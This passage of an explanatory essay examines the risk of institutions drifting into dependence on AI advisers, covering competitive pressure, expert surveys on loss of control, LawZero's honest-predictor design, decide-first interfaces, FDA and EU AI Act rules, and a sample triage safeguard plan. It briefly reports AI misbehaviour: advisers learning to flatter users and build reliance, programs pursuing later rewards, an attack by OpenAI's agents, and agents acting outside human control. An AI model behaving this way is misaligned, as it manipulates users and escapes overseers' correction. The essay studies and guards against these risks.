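Competition can keep an institution relying on an AI adviser it would prefer to restrain. Suppose two insurers use AI to assess claims. Dropping human review saves an insurer £10 million a year and takes £15 million of business from a rival that still pays for review. It also causes scandals that cost each insurer £15 million.

If only one insurer drops review, it gains £10 million overall and its rival loses £30 million. If both drop it, each loses £20 million. Each insurer is better off dropping review whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up worse off than if they had kept it. An insurer that then brings back review alone loses another £10 million.

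Military planners reason similarly. The US defence department wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Cameron Stanley, the official who gave the GenAI.mil figures, rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

But this argument is about the overall race with China, and a navy could ban chatbots from intelligence reports while still using AI elsewhere. Hospitals and courts face less pressure from rivals. Kentucky's judges, for example, returned to their old habits without losing business to competitors. For hospitals and courts, the main obstacle to dropping an AI adviser is more likely to be that replacing everything it does gets harder over time.

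The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be only 24 per cent. The premises probably aren't independent, since competition also pushes institutions towards the same leading models, so the combined chance could be higher. Even if all four are true, the result might be widespread but recoverable mistakes.

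### What if the advice is better than ours?

Following AI advice more often could save lives. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis of US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan, which found that roughly half resulted from misidentification. An AI adviser that prevented half of those mistakes would have reduced the casualties by about a quarter.

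Refusing such an adviser just to preserve human control would be hard to defend. But better average performance can come with a greater risk of a very large failure. Suppose the 100 hospitals replace their unrelated software with a single model whose error rate is 1 per cent instead of 5. The expected number of hospitals that misjudge the new disease falls from five to one, but there is now a 1 per cent chance that all 100 do. The switch may still be worthwhile, depending on how much worse it is for every hospital to fail together.

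History also gives some reason for optimism. Banks have used credit scores for decades, and Spain's police have used VioGén since 2007, without society collapsing. Kasirzadeh compares AI failures to trading errors that spread through financial markets and faults that spread through power grids, but societies have recovered from both. The best reply is that those systems did narrower jobs, whereas the same chatbot might advise a bank, its regulator and the journalists who report on both. Recovery also depends on people who know how to work without the system, and deskilling could leave fewer of them.

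A further objection is that the measured harm is small. Severe distortions appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations, and people often override AI advice, as Claude Code users do with 39 per cent of its plans. These figures come from consumers and programmers, so they don't show how intelligence analysts behave, and a single unchecked report could start a war. But such a war would be a sudden disaster made more likely by careless habits. The accumulative view requires ordinary harms to build up faster than society repairs them, which nobody has shown.

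### Will agents replace advisers first?

Drift in AI advisers might not have time to become a catastrophe, because agents are already taking over some of their work. ExecutiveBiz reports that Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, polled more than 100 federal IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in April 2026. Of these, 58 per cent said their agencies had deployed AI agents or were piloting them, but only 28 per cent were highly confident that they could do so securely. If most institutions move to agents within a few years, the greater danger may be actions those agents take without asking anyone.

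This objection is strong for office work and software but weaker where the stakes are highest, because that is where people are most determined to keep the final decision. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 96 per cent of respondents said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, a US Senate committee approved a ban on AI making nuclear launch or detonation decisions, but left out a proposal to ban it from nuclear targeting. According to the survey report's foreword, AI is also entering the systems that provide warnings and support decisions.

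A president could keep full formal authority over a nuclear launch while an AI adviser determined which warnings the president saw. With only minutes to decide, the president may have no practical way to check them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which 62 per cent of the 42 specialists who answered the nuclear questions ranked automation bias under time pressure among their top three risks.

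People's habits with an AI adviser may also influence how much freedom they give the agents that succeed it. For example, Claude Code users approved nearly every permission prompt, and Anthropic then replaced most of the prompts.

### How likely do experts think it is?

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. They also find that experts disagree widely about how likely it is, and they give no numerical estimate themselves. Their assessment is about systems that actively escape control, so it doesn't estimate the risk from gradual over-reliance. The writing group included Kasirzadeh and two of Kulveit's co-authors, so it knew the arguments about slow failure.

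The survey of US officials asked respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, adds that people in this scenario would have no way to regain control. The institute sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, and the rest included academics and technical experts.

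| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| AI operating outside human control within ten years | The median estimate was 33%. The middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050 | 40% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance |
| People gradually ceding agency to AI | 39% ranked this among the top three AI threats to US national security |

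The press release reports the first result as "33% expected that scenario to occur", but 33 per cent was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected the scenario. Mauro (2026) recounts in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey's lead author said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But a median of 33 per cent means the typical respondent thought this outcome less likely than not.

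Many respondents also seem to think people could lose control of AI without mass deaths. About 60 per cent put the chance of the catastrophe below 5 per cent, even though that question covered a much longer period.

The sample may overstate officials' concern. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and personal suggestions, which probably attracted those already interested in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, helped fund the survey. But the survey closed one day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, so the same people might give higher figures now.

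Some AI researchers are also very worried. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that surveys of AI researchers give a median of about 10 per cent. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that many computer scientists consider such warnings exaggerated.

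Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover. He thinks the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will "mediate all of our information diet". His worry is close to the concern about a few models serving everyone, so someone can dismiss a machine takeover and still worry about dependence on AI advice.

The extinction estimates don't separate these dangers. *AI National Security Scenarios* distinguishes the gradual displacement of people from decision-making from loss of control to a rogue superintelligence, but a single estimate of extinction risk can include both. Two researchers could each put the risk at 10 per cent, one thinking almost entirely of agents that escape and the other of institutions that slowly stop making their own judgments.

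## What keeps an adviser within its role?

Keeping an AI adviser within its role takes several safeguards, because each one controls only some of the things that can change. In a hospital that uses AI for triage, for example, freezing the software doesn't help if a doctor has stopped reading charts, and a careful doctor can't stop the supplier from training the next version on bad data. The hospital therefore needs to know what each safeguard leaves uncovered.

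### Agreeing on updates in advance

In the US, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve updates in advance by including a predetermined change control plan in its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that this plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they might have. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), this could be particularly useful for devices meant to evolve.

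A plan for the triage software might let the supplier retrain it every quarter but not extend it to reading doctors' notes or proposing treatments. This limits what the system does. The plan can also limit the data by specifying which records the supplier may use. The drawback is delay, because a useful change that nobody foresaw may need a new application.

A plan that compares each release only with the last can authorise drift, as in Feng and colleagues' simulations. There seems to be no study of whether real devices with a plan drift less than those without one.

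Many advisers also fall outside these rules. US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for each recommendation and aren't meant to rely primarily on the software's recommendations. The software can still formally meet this condition after doctors have stopped reviewing the basis for what it recommends.

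### An adviser with no stake in its answers

A change control plan limits updates but doesn't remove an adviser's incentive to please its users. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a system without that incentive. Its design, the Scientist AI, limits a system's goals and means of acting but not its intelligence, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* (2026).

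*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest result, a formal safety argument for an AI design. The core of the design is a program that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data separate facts from claims, which is meant to help it learn what is true instead of what people tend to say. If a doctor wrote "this patient is fine", the data record that the doctor wrote it, not that the patient was fine. The program must treat the patient being fine as one possible explanation for the note.

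The program also learns only from a fixed set of data, so training never rewards it for what happens after people read its answers. Flattering users or building their reliance therefore brings it no reward. Developers also can't choose between finished versions based on how well they perform in use, which rules out the indirect selection that led Krueger and colleagues' programs to pursue later benefits.

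A toy example in the paper illustrates the intended effect. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. The rules are the same for both directions. A predictor that meets the paper's condition therefore can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides of zero, because any pull towards +5 on one side must have an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still steer the number towards zero, which favours neither direction, so the condition doesn't rule out all steering.

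The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make a specified harm too likely even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors found among those with similar training scores, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. For example, if R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues don't measure either quantity. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training would favour such errors.

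Nobody has yet tested the argument on a finished system. The paper specifies what converting ordinary text into facts and claims must achieve, but not how to do it. It is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training met the paper's condition, and the system might still hold beliefs it can't put into words. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which would at first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems. Critics worry that this will be too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

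Even if the design works, it restrains only the AI system. The argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and doctors could still stop checking the advice they get from an honest adviser.

An honest answer can also be unhelpful if people ask the wrong question. In the sepsis example, the retrained adviser's prediction was accurate only because it took the doctors' treatment into account. The hospital would do better to ask how likely sepsis is without early treatment. The Scientist AI should be able to answer such what-if questions, because it is designed to predict the effects of an action without trying to bring them about.

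LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety. But a safer adviser may be less popular. In Naveed and Fain's study, people found the more accurate chatbot less satisfying, so a company might struggle to sell an adviser that doesn't learn to please its users.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Hiding the advice until users have made their own decision is a way to keep them thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar methods on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time.

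Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see them. The researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, automatic thinking. The table shows the results for picking the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
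|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those questions without the AI. The three methods didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

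Across all the questions, forcing made no significant difference. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the averages imply that people did about five points worse with forcing when the AI was right, although that could be chance. A later study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), points the same way. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They took no longer, but when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

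Deciding before seeing the adviser's recommendation makes people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. It is most valuable when the harm from the adviser's mistakes is much greater than the benefit people lose by ignoring its good advice.

Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with forcing when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues' sessions took about 15 minutes, so they can't show whether the benefit would last through a year of use. A tired doctor could enter a 3 for every patient and then switch to whatever the software proposes. The hospital could at least detect this, because the doctor's first answers would hardly vary.

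Doctors who decide first will notice more disagreements with the software and need some way to settle them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the doctor is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The software will be right in 77 per cent of their disagreements, so a doctor who always preferred her own answer would do harm.

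Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues on philosophical grounds that people should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but should withhold that deference in four situations:

- The case is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable expert or system disagrees.
- The person has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

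A triage doctor might know that a patient's family finds him unusually confused, while the software has only his vital signs. When doctors change a patient's category, the hospital could ask them to choose a reason from Lange's list, which would be more informative than "clinical judgement".

### Practice without the adviser

Regular work without an adviser is meant to preserve users' skills, and it also limits the adviser's influence. The evidence for this practice is mixed. People monitor automation better if they sometimes do the task themselves. But the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study worked without AI on some days, and their detection rate on those days had fallen. If the AI caused that fall, working without it some of the time wasn't enough to prevent it.

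Unaided practice can also harm patients if the adviser is good. Suppose doctors choose the right category 92 per cent of the time with the software and 88 per cent without it. If they sort 16 of the department's 80 daily patients unaided, they will make about 230 more mistakes a year. The department could avoid many of these by showing the software's category after the doctor signs and asking a second doctor to review any large disagreement. Seeing the software's category would also give the first doctor immediate feedback.

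### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these safeguards compulsory. It classifies systems for sorting emergency patients as high-risk, and three of its articles are directly relevant to drift.

| Article | Requirement | What it mainly restrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it | Its users | Whether overseers actually catch mistakes |
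| 15 | If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later ones | The data | How much feedback is too much |
| 43 | A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the developer specified the change in the original one | The system | Changes in users' habits or workload |

Article 14 relies on overseers being aware of automation bias, which is a weakness because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't reliably prevent it. A doctor may know about the bias and still accept a wrong category. The article also concerns what overseers are able to do, whereas the SCHUFA ruling concerned how heavily a lender relied on a score in practice.

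Article 43 works much like an American change control plan, so it can also authorise drift. Managers who cut review time from five minutes to one haven't modified the software, so the article wouldn't require a new assessment.

None of these requirements applies yet, so it is too early to know how well they work. The rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices. Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to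 describe updates as minor.

### When oversight provides cover

Requiring a person to oversee an AI adviser can make matters worse. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, so the requirement creates a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a person will check it, and the agency and its supplier can blame that person when the system fails.

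Suppose the hospital learns, before buying the triage software, that the software underestimates chest pain in young patients. If no doctor reviewed its output, the board would probably refuse to buy it. If a doctor must sign off on each category it assigns, the board might approve it, even though the doctor has 75 seconds per patient and accepts nearly everything. In that case, being able to rely on a doctor's signature would have made patients less safe.

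Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead. This would delay useful systems as well as bad ones. The evidence could also become outdated as users' habits changed, so the agency would need to repeat its tests.

The right to override still has value despite Green's criticism, because a doctor who spots a mistake needs it. The reviewer also doesn't always take the blame. In the case of the cancelled humanities grants, the court held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications. But an organisation shouldn't count a signature as a safeguard until a test with deliberately planted errors has shown that the people signing catch mistakes.

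### How collision-avoidance advice gained priority

An advisory system can gain authority without drifting into it, as one did in aviation. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' automated collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

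German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, then stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. Airbus later developed an autopilot mode that can fly the manoeuvre itself, so on some aircraft the system now does more than advise.

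TCAS gained a great deal of influence over pilots and controllers, but it did so openly. An international body changed the rule, and pilots could train for the change. Engineers changed the system's logic only by releasing new versions, so it didn't learn from which instructions pilots accepted.

There was an unusually good reason to make the advice binding, since the two instructions protect both aircraft only if both crews follow them. The drawback is that crews will also follow the system's rare mistakes. Triage doesn't need this kind of coordination, because a doctor who changes one patient's category doesn't make the software's advice about the next patient dangerous. A hospital that wanted to make triage advice binding would have to show that the software makes better decisions than doctors do.

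### A plan for the triage software

The hospital can combine these safeguards in a written plan before it switches the software on. The numbers here are illustrative, and a real department would have to choose its own.

The plan fixes the software's purpose, which is to propose a category from 1 to 5 for a doctor to accept or change. The plan also turns off memory and personalisation, so only a numbered release can change the advice. The supplier may retrain the software every quarter, but only on categories that doctors chose before seeing its proposal and on what later happened to patients. Doctors' ratings stay out of the training data. The hospital tests each new release on the same verified cases as the first version and the best version so far, and rejects it if its accuracy is more than one percentage point below that of either version.

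Doctors decide first for one patient in five, chosen at random. Every review gets at least two minutes, the time it takes to read a chart, so 80 patients a day need at least 160 minutes. If the number of patients doubles and the hospital can't find 320 minutes, the medical director must decide openly which patients will go without a doctor's review.

No one person can widen the software's role. If managers want to use its categories to reserve beds, for example, they must describe the new use, test it for three months and estimate how many more hours it would then take to withdraw the software. The medical director and a safety officer from outside the department must both approve the change. The safety officer comes from outside because people who use the software every day may have come to trust it too much. Approval lapses after a year unless both of them renew it.

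The plan also sets out what should prompt the hospital to act:

| What has changed | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The supplier changes the software without approval, or it fails a critical test case | Restore the last approved release the same day |
| Its users | Doctors accept at least 27 of 50 seeded errors in a quarter, compared with 40 per cent at the start | Investigate, and if it happens again the next quarter, have doctors decide first for every patient |
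| The organisation's rules | Reviews average less than two minutes for a month, or staff use the categories for an unapproved purpose | Restore the review time and stop the new use |
| The data | The software's own proposals turn up in the training records, or outcomes get worse for similar patients | Stop retraining until someone finds the cause |

The limit of 27 allows for chance. If doctors still accepted 40 per cent of wrong recommendations, they would accept 27 or more in about 3 per cent of quarters, or one false alarm every eight years. If the true rate had risen to 60 per cent, each quarterly test would have an 84 per cent chance of detecting the rise.

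The hospital withdraws the software completely if these responses don't work within two quarters, or if the supplier can't fix a dangerous fault within a week. Any senior doctor on duty can switch it off immediately, but the medical director and the safety officer must both agree to turn it back on. Some doctors will switch it off unnecessarily, which is tolerable as long as the department can manage without it.

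To make sure the hospital can still withdraw the software, the department works without it for one 12-hour shift a month, less than 2 per cent of its hours. If patients wait too long during that shift, the hospital adds no new uses for the software until it has trained or hired enough staff. Without these drills, the hospital might discover only in an emergency that it could no longer withdraw the software.

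Nobody has tested this combination of safeguards, and it takes staff time, which an overstretched hospital may not have. Staff could also loosen the plan gradually. After two alarms, a manager might suggest raising the limit from 27 seeded errors to 30, and a year later to 33. Any change to the plan should need the same two approvals as widening the adviser's role, and the form should show the original limit next to the proposed one.
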